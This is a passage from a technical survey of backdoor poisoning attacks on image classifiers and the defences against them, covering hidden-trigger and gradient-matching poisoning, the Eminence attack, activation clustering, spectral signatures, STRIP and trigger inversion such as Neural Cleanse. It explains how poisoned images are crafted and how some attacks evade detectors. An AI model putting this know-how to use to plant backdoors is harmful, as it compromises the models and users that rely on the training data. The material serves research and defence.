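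The researchers tested this on AlexNet, an older convolutional network. The victim kept all the pretrained layers except the last unchanged and trained the classifier to distinguish two classes, with 800 clean images of each. The trigger was 30 by 30 pixels on a 224 by 224 image, or 1.8% of its area, and could appear anywhere in the image. The attacker needed images of the two classes and about five minutes on one graphics processor to produce 100 poisoned images.

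Saha and colleagues compared their attack with an ordinary dirty-label BadNets attack. They report how many triggered images the network still classified correctly. With only two classes, all the others count as successes for the attacker, which gives these attack success rates:

| Poisoned images | BadNets | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44.5% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| 200 | 73.0% | 70.0% |
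| 400 | 77.7% | 78.6% |

Matching activations therefore made the attack much harder to see but no more successful. The attack also still needed a reasonably large trigger. With 100 poisoned images, a 15 by 15 patch succeeded 37% of the time and a 60 by 60 patch 88%.

The attack was weaker when the trigger had to work on images from more classes. In a 20-class classifier, it succeeded 69% of the time on images from one chosen source class, but only 31% of the time when the images could come from any class except the target.

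The main weakness is that the victim has to keep the layers the attacker used. In a version that matched activations in an earlier layer, the success rate was 50% when the victim retrained only the last layer and 35% when they retrained the last three. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) tried the attack on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and it succeeded only about 4% of the time. In the example above, training does not require a new network to give the altered dog image the activations (0, 3, 2). The network can learn to recognise the image as an ordinary dog without learning anything about the trigger.

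### Matching gradients

Souri and colleagues' own attack also keeps the trigger out of the training data, but it tries to influence how the victim's network learns. They calculate two gradients on the surrogate. The first, g_train, shows how training on the altered images, with their correct labels, would change the weights. The second, g_adv, shows how the weights would change if the network trained directly on triggered images with the target label. They then alter the images to minimise

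1 − (g_train · g_adv) / (‖g_train‖ × ‖g_adv‖)

This value is 0 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. If it is close to 0, each training step on the altered images also trains the network to respond to the trigger, although the trigger never appears in the training images.

The victim's weights change throughout training, so a match calculated on one fixed surrogate goes out of date. With 500 poisoned images, retraining the surrogate on the altered images during the attack raised the success rate on ResNet-18 from 63% to 85%. With 50 poisoned images, the success rate was 25%.

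These figures are for a surrogate with the victim's architecture. With a single ResNet-18 surrogate, the success rate fell to 29% on MobileNetV2 and 32% on VGG11. Using several surrogates with different architectures, none of them the victim's, gave success rates between 42% and 70%. On the full ImageNet dataset, with surrogates of the victim's architecture, poisoning 0.05% of the images (about 640, or roughly half of a typical class) gave success rates of 44% on ResNet-18 and 41% on MobileNetV2.

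Lederer and colleagues used the same objective to adjust their poisoned images. Their results suggest that gradient matching transfers better when the trigger itself comes from a surrogate model. When transferred from ResNet-18 to VGG11, their attack succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 32% for Souri and colleagues' colourful patch. The two triggers also differ in size and visibility, so optimisation may not explain the whole difference.

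### Using activation maps to place a patch

The attacker might also use a surrogate to decide where to place a patch. Class activation maps show which parts of an image matter most to a network's decision. *Let's Focus* (2024) describes Grad-CAM, a widely used version that doesn't require changes to the network's architecture. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of a class score with respect to each channel in the last convolutional layer and averages it over the channel's map to get a weight. It then multiplies each map by its weight and adds the results to show which regions support the class. If a channel that responds to wheels has a weight of 2 and an activation of 3 in the lower left, it adds 6 to the combined map there.

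Averaging these maps over many images would show where the surrogate usually detects the object. A patch placed there covers some of the features that support the correct class, which could make the trigger more effective. The patch could also cause errors by hiding the object, even in a network without a backdoor.

There is little evidence of how much this helps a poison-only attacker. Abad and colleagues found that no position was best on every dataset, so a map from one dataset may be a poor guide to another. In Souri and colleagues' experiments, the success rate rose from 19% when the patch was always in the bottom right corner to 34% when its position varied. Pang and colleagues found that most of the attacks they tested worked better when the trigger's pixels did not have to form a single block, though the attacker in their experiments also trains the model. An attacker who uses a map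 to pick one fixed spot can neither vary the trigger's position nor spread out its pixels.

### A trigger between the classes

The lowest poisoning rate comes from an attack called Eminence, which Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Eminence in Shadow*. The trigger is a faint pattern blended into the whole image. The attacker optimises it so that triggered images from every class have nearly the same activations in a surrogate's penultimate layer. This means minimising the average of

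‖F(T(x)) − F(T(x′))‖

over pairs of different images x and x′, where F gives the penultimate-layer activations.

The researchers expect the triggered images to end up in the space between the classes, which contains very few clean images. A handful of poisoned images could then determine how the network labels that space, much as the white square could become strong evidence for "airplane" because no clean image contained it. But the objective does not require the triggered images to end up there, since it would be just as low if they all looked exactly like a frog. The proof that they lie between the classes assumes that their average is not much closer to one class than to another.

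The abstract that Feng and colleagues posted in December 2025 gives a poisoning rate below 0.1%, while the published version gives 0.01% or less. The experiments in the paper's tables use 0.01%, which is five images in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and ten in Tiny-ImageNet.

With so few images, the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time on three convolutional networks and all three datasets, with both dirty and clean labels. This held even when the surrogate had a different architecture. Attacks on three transformers using a ResNet-34 surrogate succeeded between 87% and almost 100% of the time. Narcissus, the next best attack at the same poisoning rate, reached 39% on CIFAR-10. The attacker also needs relatively little data to optimise the trigger. Images equal to 5% of the training set gave a success rate of about 90%, and 15% to 20% gave nearly 100%.

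Feng and colleagues state that BadNets needs a poisoning rate of 7% to exceed 90% success. But in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli and colleagues reached 100% on CIFAR-10 at 0.3%, and Yang and colleagues reached 98% with 20 well-chosen images. Eminence still uses fewer images than either, but its advantage over a plain patch is much smaller than the paper's comparison suggests.

Clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet fell by 2 to 8 points in the convolutional networks. Changing ten images out of 100,000 is unlikely to cause a drop that large, so the clean and poisoned networks may have differed in some other way. The tables also omit the trigger's success rate on a network trained without poisoned images. A pattern that makes all images look alike to a network could push most of them into a single class even without poisoning. If that were the target class, the attack would appear to work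 without a backdoor.

Feng and colleagues' theory does not explain such a high success rate from five images either. They consider the margin, which is the target class's score minus that of a competing class. Each of k poisoned images changes the margin by at most B and raises it by μ on average. If kμ/2 is more than the amount by which the target was originally behind, then the probability that the attack fails is at most

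e^(−kμ² / 8B²)

Because μ cannot be larger than B, the highest success rate this guarantees with five images is 1 − e^(−5/8), or 46%. Guaranteeing 95% would take at least 24 images. The proof also assumes that the poisoned images act independently and that each one helps the attacker on average, which is a large part of what has to be shown.

### When a surrogate is worth the cost

A surrogate helps little in a dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10, where a plain patch already reaches a 100% success rate at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. According to Lederer and colleagues, an earlier dirty-label attack that used a universal perturbation reached 96% to 100% on the same dataset, so training a surrogate and optimising the pattern did not improve the success rate, although it did make the trigger fainter.

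The attack has more room for improvement when the attacker has fewer images, the dataset is harder, or the labels have to stay correct. The attacker can also improve it without optimising the trigger, by choosing which images to poison. With the same plain patch, this raised Nguyen and colleagues' clean-label success rate from 31% to as much as 90%, and Yang and colleagues saw a large gain with dirty labels too. Both selection methods needed only a public pretrained network, whereas optimising the trigger usually requires training a surrogate on data like the victim's, and the trigger may still not transfer.

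An attacker can combine selecting useful images with optimising the trigger. Lederer and colleagues poisoned the images with the largest gradients, and the optimised patch still did much better than the ordinary one. The evidence for surrogate-derived triggers is therefore strongest for clean-label poisoning. For very small dirty-label budgets, the main evidence is Eminence, but its trigger needs to be tested on networks trained without poisoned data to show how much of its success comes from the backdoor.

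Plain patches work when the victim trains from scratch, even though an arbitrary logo did badly in Liu and colleagues' attack. Training from scratch also trains the early layers, so the pattern doesn't need to excite any particular neuron beforehand. Existing activations matter most when the victim changes little of a pretrained network, as in the 2017 face recognition test that retrained only the last layer.

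None of these experiments shows that using activations to design a patch allows it to be smaller when the victim trains from scratch. Lederer and colleagues' optimised patch was large, Saha and colleagues' was random, and Eminence changes the whole image. The closest evidence is Pang and colleagues' test with 3 by 3 patches, in which a neuron-derived pattern did better than a fixed one. But their attacker retrained a finished model, and the advantage disappeared when the victim retrained every layer. For a small patch in a poisoned training set, there is better evidence for using a contrasting colour and choosing images carefully than for deriving the pattern from activations.

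## Detecting images that carry the trigger

Before deployment, a developer who has the training data can search it for poisoned images, remove them and retrain the model. After deployment, whoever runs the model can check each new image for the trigger before trusting the predicted label. This check doesn't remove the backdoor, but it also works for someone who downloaded the finished model without the training data.

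### Same label, different activations

In the earlier example, an attacker added a white square to 150 pictures of frogs, trucks and cats and labelled them "airplane". The trained network gives those pictures the same label as the 5,000 real airplanes, but based on different activations. A real airplane activates channels that respond to wings, while a poisoned frog activates the channel for the square and the channels for frog skin, which the network still uses to classify clean frogs.

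Suppose the weights for "airplane" are 2 for a wing channel, −1 for a frog-skin channel and 3 for the square's channel. An airplane with activations (4, 0, 0) scores 8. A poisoned frog with activations (0, 4, 4) also scores 8, but its activations are far from the airplane's.

Pixels are much less useful for this, because a small square changes few of them and photographs of one class already differ enormously.

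### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, turned this difference into a screening method that needs no trusted data:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Run every training image through it and record the penultimate-layer activations.
3. Group the images by label and reduce each image's activations to ten numbers.
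4. Split each group into two clusters.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The researchers included the third step because distances between points become less informative when each point has hundreds of coordinates. They used independent component analysis, which searches for combinations of activations that vary as independently of one another as possible.

They used k-means for the fourth step. It places two centres among the points, assigns each image to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until nothing changes. K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the last step is needed to tell whether the class is poisoned.

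One test compares the clusters' sizes. When 15% of a digit class was poisoned, its two clusters held 15% and 85% of the images. Clean classes split more evenly, although the most uneven split was 30% to 70%.

Another test is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each image, a is the average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is the average distance to the other cluster. The image's score is

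(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the class's score is the average. An image with a = 2 and b = 8 scores 0.75. Clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11. Seven of the ten poisoned classes scored 0.15 or more, and the others scored 0.13, 0.10 and 0.09.

Both tests can fail on the same class. The researchers poisoned 30% of a class of warning signs, which split 29% to 71% with a silhouette score of 0.09. The clean class of handwritten 4s split 30% to 70% with the same score.

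The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the removed images. Without training images that pair the square with the label "airplane", the new network will label most of the poisoned frogs as frogs. The researchers divided the number of removed images that the new network assigned their given label by the number it assigned the most common other label. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones, so a threshold of 1 separated them, but the test requires an extra training run.

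On MNIST with 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the network's activations put 99.97% of the images in the right group, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method was almost as accurate when the researchers merged 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and poisoned it with three other digits, so ordinary variety within a class barely reduced its accuracy. On American traffic signs, it made no mistakes with 15% or 33% of the class poisoned. The researchers couldn't implant a traffic-sign backdoor with 10% or less, so they did not test the small shares that later attacks use.

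### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each image separately instead of forming clusters. Write R(x_i) for the activations of image i in a late layer and R̄ for their average over all n images with the same label. The defender first centres the activations:

c_i = R(x_i) − R̄

Then the defender finds the direction v, of length 1, along which the centred activations vary most. This is the direction that maximises

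Σ (c_i · v)²

and it is the top singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the c_i. Each image's outlier score is its squared projection on that direction:

τ_i = (c_i · v)²

The defender removes the highest-scoring images from each class and retrains the classifier from scratch. The number removed from each class is 1.5 times an upper bound on how many poisoned images that class could contain.

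As an example, take ten images labelled "airplane" and only two neurons, one for blue backgrounds and one for the white square.

| Images | Background neuron | Square neuron | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 clean | 1 | 0 | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| 4 clean | 3 | 0 | (1, −1) | 1 |
| 1 poisoned | 1 | 5 | (−1, 4) | 16 |
| 1 poisoned | 3 | 5 | (1, 4) | 16 |

The squared values add up to 10 for the background neuron and 40 for the square neuron. The two neurons are uncorrelated and the square neuron has the larger sum, so v points along it, and the poisoned images score 16 times as high as the clean ones. With an upper bound of two poisoned images, the defender removes three images: both poisoned ones and one clean one.

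Now suppose the square raises its neuron only to 1. The sum for that neuron falls to 1.6, so v points along the background neuron instead. Every image then scores 1, so the poisoned images can't be identified by their scores.

Tran and colleagues prove a general condition under which the method works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of the clean and the poisoned activations in any direction. The scores separate nearly all the images correctly if

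(distance between the clean and poisoned averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

At ε = 5%, the averages must be about 11σ apart. The 20 images that Yang and colleagues needed for their attack on CIFAR-10 make up 0.4% of the target class, which raises the required distance to 39σ. The method can still succeed at smaller distances, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker uses fewer images.

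The researchers added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, using a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. In one case, the poisoned images raised the largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884 and the next largest only from 892 to 1,031, so nearly all of the extra variation lay in one direction. In 14 of the 16 main tests, a single round of removal left ten or fewer poisoned images. In the other two, which had the weakest backdoors before removal, it left 57 and 24 out of 250. After retraining, the attack success rate was always within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

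These attacks were fairly easy to detect because all the poisoned images in a test came from one class, such as cars relabelled as cats. The images therefore shared the features of that class as well as the trigger, whereas poisoned images from nine classes have less in common.

The method also discards many clean images, because it removes the same number from every class. With a bound of 250, it removes 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them clean. Clean accuracy still stayed between 92% and 93%. Because the method removes images even from a clean dataset, it cannot show whether a dataset is poisoned.

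*SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for networks that several parties train together, builds on the idea by using the same top direction to find suspicious images.

### Heatmap clustering

Activations record what the network found in an image, but not directly where. The heatmap clustering method of Schulth and colleagues uses location. It passes the predicted class's score back through the layers, dividing it among the neurons that contributed to it, until every pixel has a share. These shares form a heatmap of the pixels the network relied on. In an image of a real 80 km/h sign, these pixels should be spread over the digits, but if the image shows a 50 km/h sign with a sticker and is labelled as 80, many of them should be on the sticker.

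The researchers keep the pixels that account for 99% of the total and cluster the heatmaps with k-means. They measure the distance between two heatmaps by comparing the distances between pixels within each one, so two images with the same sticker in different places count as similar.

The method was tested on German traffic signs with a 3 by 3 pixel sticker placed randomly near the centre. The attack success rate was 100% in every row of the table. The percentages in the first column are shares of the poisoned class.

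| Share poisoned | Activation clustering: poison found | Clean images flagged | Heatmap clustering: poison found | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 90.8% | 3.3% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 15% | 99.3% | 27.5% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 96.2% | 13.8% | 92.9% | 0% |
| 5% | 20.7% | 40.1% | 90.8% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 0% | 46.0% | 0% | 46.1% |

Heatmap clustering was much better at a poisoning rate of 5%. At higher rates, its main advantage was that it flagged almost no clean images. At 2%, both methods split the clean images roughly in half and missed all the poisoned ones.

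Activation clustering did better against clean-label poisoning, finding 84% of the poisoned images at a poisoning share of 5%. This is surprising because those images show the target class's own features. The method probably worked because the attacker had first distorted the images to make the sign less useful to the network, so the network had to rely on the sticker.

Heatmap clustering loses its advantage over activation clustering when the trigger is faint. With a third of the class poisoned and a sticker that changed each colour value by 64 out of 255, heatmap clustering found 74% of the poisoned images and activation clustering found 90%. Activation clustering also flagged more clean images (7% compared with 1%). The lower detection rate for heatmap clustering fits the method's design, since a faint sticker makes the heatmap less concentrated on one spot.

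The evidence comes from one small network and one dataset, in experiments where the defender already knows which class is suspect. The method is also far slower than activation clustering. Schulth and colleagues suggest using activation clustering first and heatmaps only for classes that look suspicious.

### Too few poisoned images, or too many

The performance of all these methods depends on the poisoned share of the target class, not the poisoning rate. In a dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of 0.3% adds 150 images to a class of 5,000, so 2.9% of the enlarged class is poisoned. That share is close to the 2% at which both clustering methods failed on traffic signs, and the BadNets attack already succeeds every time at a 0.3% poisoning rate.

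At high poisoning rates, the poisoned images outnumber the clean ones in the target class. A rate of 5% on CIFAR-100 adds 2,500 images to a class of 500. A defender who discarded the smaller cluster would then discard the clean images.

This may explain a failure in a recent evaluation. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that, at 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, activation clustering found none of the poisoned images. The researchers trace this to the rule that looks for a minority cluster. Spectral signatures did hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.545, and the researchers have no explanation for that. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5.)

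If the 10% is a share of the whole training set and all the poisoned images went to one class, about half of that class was poisoned. The average then lies midway between the two groups. In the two-neuron example, five clean images at 0 and five poisoned ones at 5 have an average of 2.5. The two groups differ from that average only in sign, which squaring removes, so every image gets the same score of 2.5² = 6.25. Detection would then be near chance even if the two groups were perfectly separate.

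Removing most of the poisoned examples may not stop the attack either. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) tested spectral signatures and activation clustering on a classifier of spoken commands. Spectral signatures removed 70% of the poisoned recordings and 43% of the clean ones, while activation clustering removed 4% of the poisoned recordings and 24% of the clean ones. The attack success rate stayed above 99% with either defense. Similarly, with images, a filter that removes 90% of 1,500 poisoned examples leaves 150, which is enough for a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10.

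### Attacks that reduce the separation

Poisoned images need not have distinctive activations, and researchers have built attacks that make them less distinctive. Saha and colleagues tested the spectral signatures defense against their hidden-trigger attack. They told the defender which class was poisoned and let the method flag 135 images, although only 100 were poisoned. The method found none of the 100 for most pairs of classes, and almost half in the best case.

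Two attacks in Tajalli and colleagues' footprint study, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, target the separation between poisoned and clean images in the penultimate layer. The table gives the attack success rate for ResNet-18 at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, with the silhouette score in brackets. This score measures how far apart the poisoned and clean images are when their true labels as poisoned or clean are already known, so it is not comparable with the scores from activation clustering.

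| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% (0.36) | 99.8% (0.46) | 94.0% (0.46) | 86.7% (0.26) |
| Adap-Patch | 92.2% (0.05) | 2.98% (0.06) | 0.26% (0.25) | 0.57% (−0.05) |
| Blend | 94.8% (0.28) | 88.6% (0.38) | 84.2% (0.42) | 73.5% (0.10) |
| Adap-Blend | 87.9% (0.15) | 82.0% (0.19) | 81.6% (0.31) | 54.4% (−0.07) |
| Narcissus | 98.9% (−0.01) | 33.1% (0.06) | 99.0% (0.30) | 13.6% (−0.02) |

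On CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch nearly eliminates the separation and still succeeds 92.2% of the time. It fails on the other three datasets, so its low scores there mean little. Its success rate is also erratic within CIFAR-10, where it fell from 92.2% to 30.1% when the poisoning rate was raised from 0.3% to 5%.

An attack can hide in the activations and still succeed. Adap-Blend has about half the separation of Blend on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and its success rate is only about 7 points lower. Narcissus, a clean-label attack, has a score near zero on CIFAR-10 and succeeds almost every time.

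Even an ordinary attack can succeed without producing a separate cluster. At a poisoning rate of 5% on Imagenette, Blend succeeded 98.9% of the time with a silhouette score of 0.02, while the BadNets patch scored 0.59. Backdoor training therefore often produces this separation, especially with patches, but doesn't have to. A developer who finds a distinct cluster has good reason to inspect it, but finding none is weak evidence that the data is clean.

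Tajalli and colleagues also ran ten defences, including spectral signatures, on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Attacks that caused only small changes in the activations tended to evade detectors that examine them. No single measure predicted the outcome for every defence.

### Blending a suspect image with clean ones

At test time, the defender has one image and wants to know whether a trigger determined its label. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) blend the image separately with many clean ones and watch the network's output. Blending a clean frog image with images of a truck, a ship and a cat makes the output uncertain, but if the frog image carries a working trigger, the network predicts "airplane" for every blend.

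They measure the uncertainty by entropy. For N blended copies, with y_nc the probability that the network gives to class c for copy n, the score is

H = −(1/N) × Σ_n Σ_c y_nc × log₂ y_nc

A copy that the network labels "frog" or "truck" with 50% probability each contributes 1 bit of entropy. A copy that it labels "airplane" with 99.9% probability contributes about 0.01 bits. The defender flags images whose copies have unusually low average entropy.

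The formula measures how uncertain the network's prediction is for each copy, not whether the label changes from copy to copy. If the network labelled one copy a truck and the next a ship, each with probability 1, H would be 0, the same as for a perfect trigger. The test therefore relies on blended pictures without the trigger producing uncertain predictions, which they usually do.

The defender needs only clean images to set the threshold. On CIFAR-10 with one trigger, the clean images had an average entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Assuming a normal distribution, flagging images with entropy below 0.28 gives a false alarm rate of about 1%. All 2,000 triggered images had an entropy below 0.00000001.

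At that false alarm rate, STRIP missed none of the triggered images on CIFAR-10 or the German traffic signs. It missed 1.85% of the MNIST digits with a nine-pixel square, more than the overall "less than 1%" in the paper's abstract. Accepting 3% false alarms reduced the misses to 0.75%. The test also detected large triggers and faint ones, missing only 0.1% of images when the trigger was 90% transparent. On the traffic signs, ten blended copies were enough, and checking an image added about 6 milliseconds to the classifier's 4.6.

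The test assumes that the trigger works on every kind of image. Gao and colleagues built a backdoor meant to work on only seven of CIFAR-10's classes. It succeeded on 98.2% of triggered images from those classes but on less than 20% of triggered ships and trucks. Blending can disturb the features that such a backdoor needs in addition to the trigger, which makes the output less stable. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed, but the researchers concluded that a defender without examples of triggered images probably could not detect the attack.

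### Pasting parts of a suspect image into clean ones

Blending changes every pixel, which can destroy some triggers. In *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) cut and paste instead. Their method needs only 30 clean images and the network's output labels, whereas STRIP needs its output probabilities.

Let z be the suspect image, x₁ to x_n the clean images, and U the central region of an image. One measurement pastes the centre of z into each clean image and counts how often the label of z comes along:

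r = share of the n clean images for which f(x_i with the centre of z) = f(z)

Another pastes the centre of each clean image into z and counts how often the label of z survives:

s = share of the n clean images for which f(z with the centre of x_i) = f(z)

Suppose z is a picture of a frog with a white square in the corner, and the network labels it "airplane". Pasting the centres of 30 other pictures over the frog, one at a time, hides the frog but leaves the square visible. If the network still labels 29 of the 30 resulting pictures "airplane", s is about 0.97. For a genuine picture of an airplane, the pasted centres would cover most of the airplane, and s would be much lower. If the square were in the middle of z, r would detect it instead, because pasting the centre of z onto other pictures would copy the square too.

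Two further measurements count how often the clean images keep their own labels after the same operations. The last measurement adds random noise to z and counts how often z's label stays the same. The researchers repeat each pasting measurement with 16 sizes of central region, from 10% to 90% of the image's height, and the noise measurement with 16 noise strengths. They then train standard outlier detectors on the values for the 30 clean images and flag any image whose values look different from those.

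The table compares AUROC scores on some of their attacks, with 15% of the training images poisoned.

| Trigger | Dataset | Pasting test | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central pixel | MNIST | 0.989 | 0.782 |
| One pixel in each corner | MNIST | 0.953 | 0.937 |
| Each digit labelled as the next | MNIST | 0.938 | 0.457 |
| White square | Traffic signs | 0.969 | 0.932 |
| Sunglasses | Faces | 0.986 | 0.918 |
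| Colour filter over the whole image | Traffic signs | 0.930 | 0.402 |
| WaNet (warping) | CIFAR-10 | 0.924 | 0.510 |
| WaNet (warping) | Traffic signs | 0.992 | 0.424 |

Both tests detect localised triggers well, apart from STRIP's weaker result on the single central pixel. This is because an effective small patch has to outweigh the object in the picture, so it has a large effect on the target class's score. In the example from the beginning, a trigger added 5.4 to the target's score. If blending halved that effect, the trigger would still multiply the odds of the target class by about 15, while the object's features would have to compete with those of a second object. A small patch also fits entirely inside or entirely outside a pasted region, so cutting and pasting may move it but doesn't damage it, whereas the object is larger and usually gets cut.

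By the same reasoning, blending can fail on warping and colour filters because it can destroy triggers that are spread over the whole image. It also fails when each digit's new label depends on the original digit, because blending in another digit changes the prediction. Pasting alone also works poorly on WaNet, where removing the noise measurement lowered the AUROC from 0.924 to 0.508 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.992 to 0.746 on traffic signs.

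STRIP scored lower here than its developers reported for similar patches. Fu and colleagues gave it few clean images and used different networks and triggers, so the comparison partly reflects conditions that their own method was designed for. They found no simple way to build an attack that evades all five measurements, but an attacker who specifically tried to might do better. WaNet on CIFAR-10 came closest to evading them. With a threshold chosen on 100 further clean images, the test caught 87% of WaNet's triggered images and wrongly flagged 11% of clean ones.

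False alarms matter more in use than in these tests, because half the test images carried the trigger. If only 100 out of a million incoming images carry it, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate flags about 10,000 clean images. A single flagged image is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. A run of flagged images that all receive the same label and contain the same small patch would be much stronger evidence.

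## Reconstructing the trigger from a suspect model

Someone who downloads a finished classifier usually has no training set to inspect and has never seen the trigger. They can still search for a pattern that acts as a trigger, using the model's weights and some clean, correctly labelled images that they collect. The search resembles activation maximisation, except that the aim is to change the predicted label of every image instead of exciting a chosen neuron.

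### Neural Cleanse

Wang and colleagues introduced this kind of trigger inversion in 2019. A pattern that makes a clean classifier label frogs, trucks and cats as "airplane" must be large, because it has to outweigh the real features of all of them. The attacker's trigger already has this effect in a backdoored classifier, so the smallest pattern that works there can be no larger than the trigger.

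For each class t, the defender looks for the mask m and pattern Δ that minimise

Σ L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ), t) + λ × ‖m‖₁

L is the classification loss, the sum runs over the clean images x, and ‖m‖₁ is the mask's ℓ1 norm, which is the total of its values. The first term is low when the pattern makes the model classify the images as t, and the second is low when the mask covers little of the picture. The weight λ balances the two terms, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the clean images. They also let each mask value vary between 0 and 1, because gradient descent can't optimize values that must be either 0 or 1.

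The search produces one mask per class, and the defender then checks whether any mask is abnormally small. Suppose a ten-class model gives mask norms of 62, 58, 65, 60, 55, 63, 59, 61, 57 and 12. The median is 59.5. The distances from it are 2.5, 1.5, 5.5, 0.5, 4.5, 3.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 47.5, and the median of these, the median absolute deviation, is 2.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation if the data are normally distributed. The last class therefore has an anomaly index of

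47.5 / (1.4826 × 2.5) ≈ 12.8

The defender flags any class with an unusually small mask and an index above 2. The next highest index here is 1.5, for the class with a norm of 65.

The ordinary mean and standard deviation would work much worse. The norm of 12 lowers the mean to 55.2 and raises the standard deviation to 14.7, so the last class would be only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean. With ten values, no class can be more than three standard deviations from the mean, however small its mask.

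Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. Four had BadNets backdoors triggered by a white square covering roughly 1% of the image, and two were face recognition networks from Liu and colleagues' 2018 attack. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while the clean versions all scored below 2.

In a network that recognises 1,283 people, the method flagged the target class and 23 others that the attacker had not targeted. If the norms were normally distributed, about 2% of clean classes, or 29 people, would fall below the threshold by chance. But the method flagged no classes in the clean version of the same network, so chance probably doesn't explain the extra 23. Wang and colleagues think these classes are easier to reach with a small pattern.

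Searching every class is slow. On the same network, each class took 14.6 seconds and the whole search took 5.2 hours. The researchers reduced this to 1.3 hours by stopping the search early for every class, then finishing it only for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and 100 random ones for comparison.

### Why a small trigger is easier to find

The outlier test assumes that the trigger is much smaller than the patterns needed for clean classes. Wang and colleagues checked this by enlarging a white square on 32 by 32 traffic sign images. The recovered masks grew with the square, and once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the target's anomaly index fell below the threshold. The limit was about 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for faces, which had 1,283 classes. The researchers think that having more classes makes the patterns for clean classes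 larger, so the test can still detect a larger trigger.

Most poisoning experiments use patches far below these limits. A 3 by 3 square, for example, has a mask norm of 9. An attacker who shrinks a patch to hide it from people therefore makes the target class easier to find with this test, as long as the backdoor still works.

The trigger's size is only an upper limit on the size of the recovered pattern. A pattern blended into a whole 32 by 32 image at a strength of 0.2 has a mask norm of 0.2 × 1,024 = 205, more than that of a 14 by 14 square. Yet in later tests on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse flagged 59 of 60 models with such a backdoor. The networks presumably responded to only part of the pattern, so a much smaller mask was enough to trigger the backdoor.

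### Searching without a mask

Neural Cleanse multiplies the pattern by the mask, which makes the search harder. The gradient for a pixel's colour is proportional to its mask value, so when that value is close to 0, the colour hardly changes from one step to the next, even if a different colour would make the pixel useful. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) found that the search often gets stuck at poor solutions and leaves many small mask values that it cannot remove without weakening the trigger.

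They optimise the pixel changes directly. Each colour value has one variable for increases and another for decreases. A variable b produces a change of

½ × (tanh(b) + 1) × 255

This is 0.6 when b is −3, 127.5 when b is 0 and 254.4 when b is 3. The curve is flat at both ends, so the search tends to leave a pixel almost unchanged or change it as much as possible. If a single variable covered both increases and decreases, leaving a pixel unchanged would correspond to the steepest part of the curve, where the search would rarely settle. Tao and colleagues also penalise the total change, counting only the colour channel that changes most at each position.

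The new method and Neural Cleanse were compared on clean networks, using each to find patterns that make a network classify images of one class as another. On CIFAR-10, the Neural Cleanse patterns worked on 65.5% of test images on average, and the new method's patterns on 78.2%. Trimming the Neural Cleanse patterns to the same number of pixels as the new method's reduced their success rate to 39.8%. On eight pairs of ImageNet classes, Neural Cleanse changed more than 25,000 of the 50,176 pixels and succeeded 42% of the time. The new method changed between 432 and 822 pixels, succeeded 62% of the time and took about half as long.

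The gain in detecting backdoors was smaller. On 300 models from TrojAI, a US research programme on detecting backdoored networks, an existing scanner was already close to 90% accurate. Replacing its search with Tao and colleagues' method raised its accuracy by 2 percentage points.

Their method also flagged four published models backdoored with WaNet, a warping attack, giving anomaly indices of 2.25 to 3.15. Neural Cleanse gave indices of 1.03 to 1.74 on the same models and missed all four. WaNet changes the whole image, but Tao and colleagues found that the networks had learned simple features such as curly lines, which a small pattern can imitate. Four models are too few to estimate a detection rate.

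### Exciting one neuron at a time

The search can also start inside the network. *ABS* (Artificial Brain Stimulation; Liu, Lee et al., 2019) sets a neuron's activation to different levels and records how the class scores change. It treats a neuron as suspicious if the neuron strongly raises the same class's score whatever the picture shows.

Suppose the score for "airplane" trails the winning class by at most 8 points on the defender's images. A penultimate-layer neuron with a weight of 3 for "airplane" and 0 for the other classes adds 12 points when its activation rises from 0 to 4, so the model labels every image "airplane". The same rise in a neuron with a weight of 0.5 for "airplane" adds only 2 points, which changes the label only for images where "airplane" trailed by less than 2.

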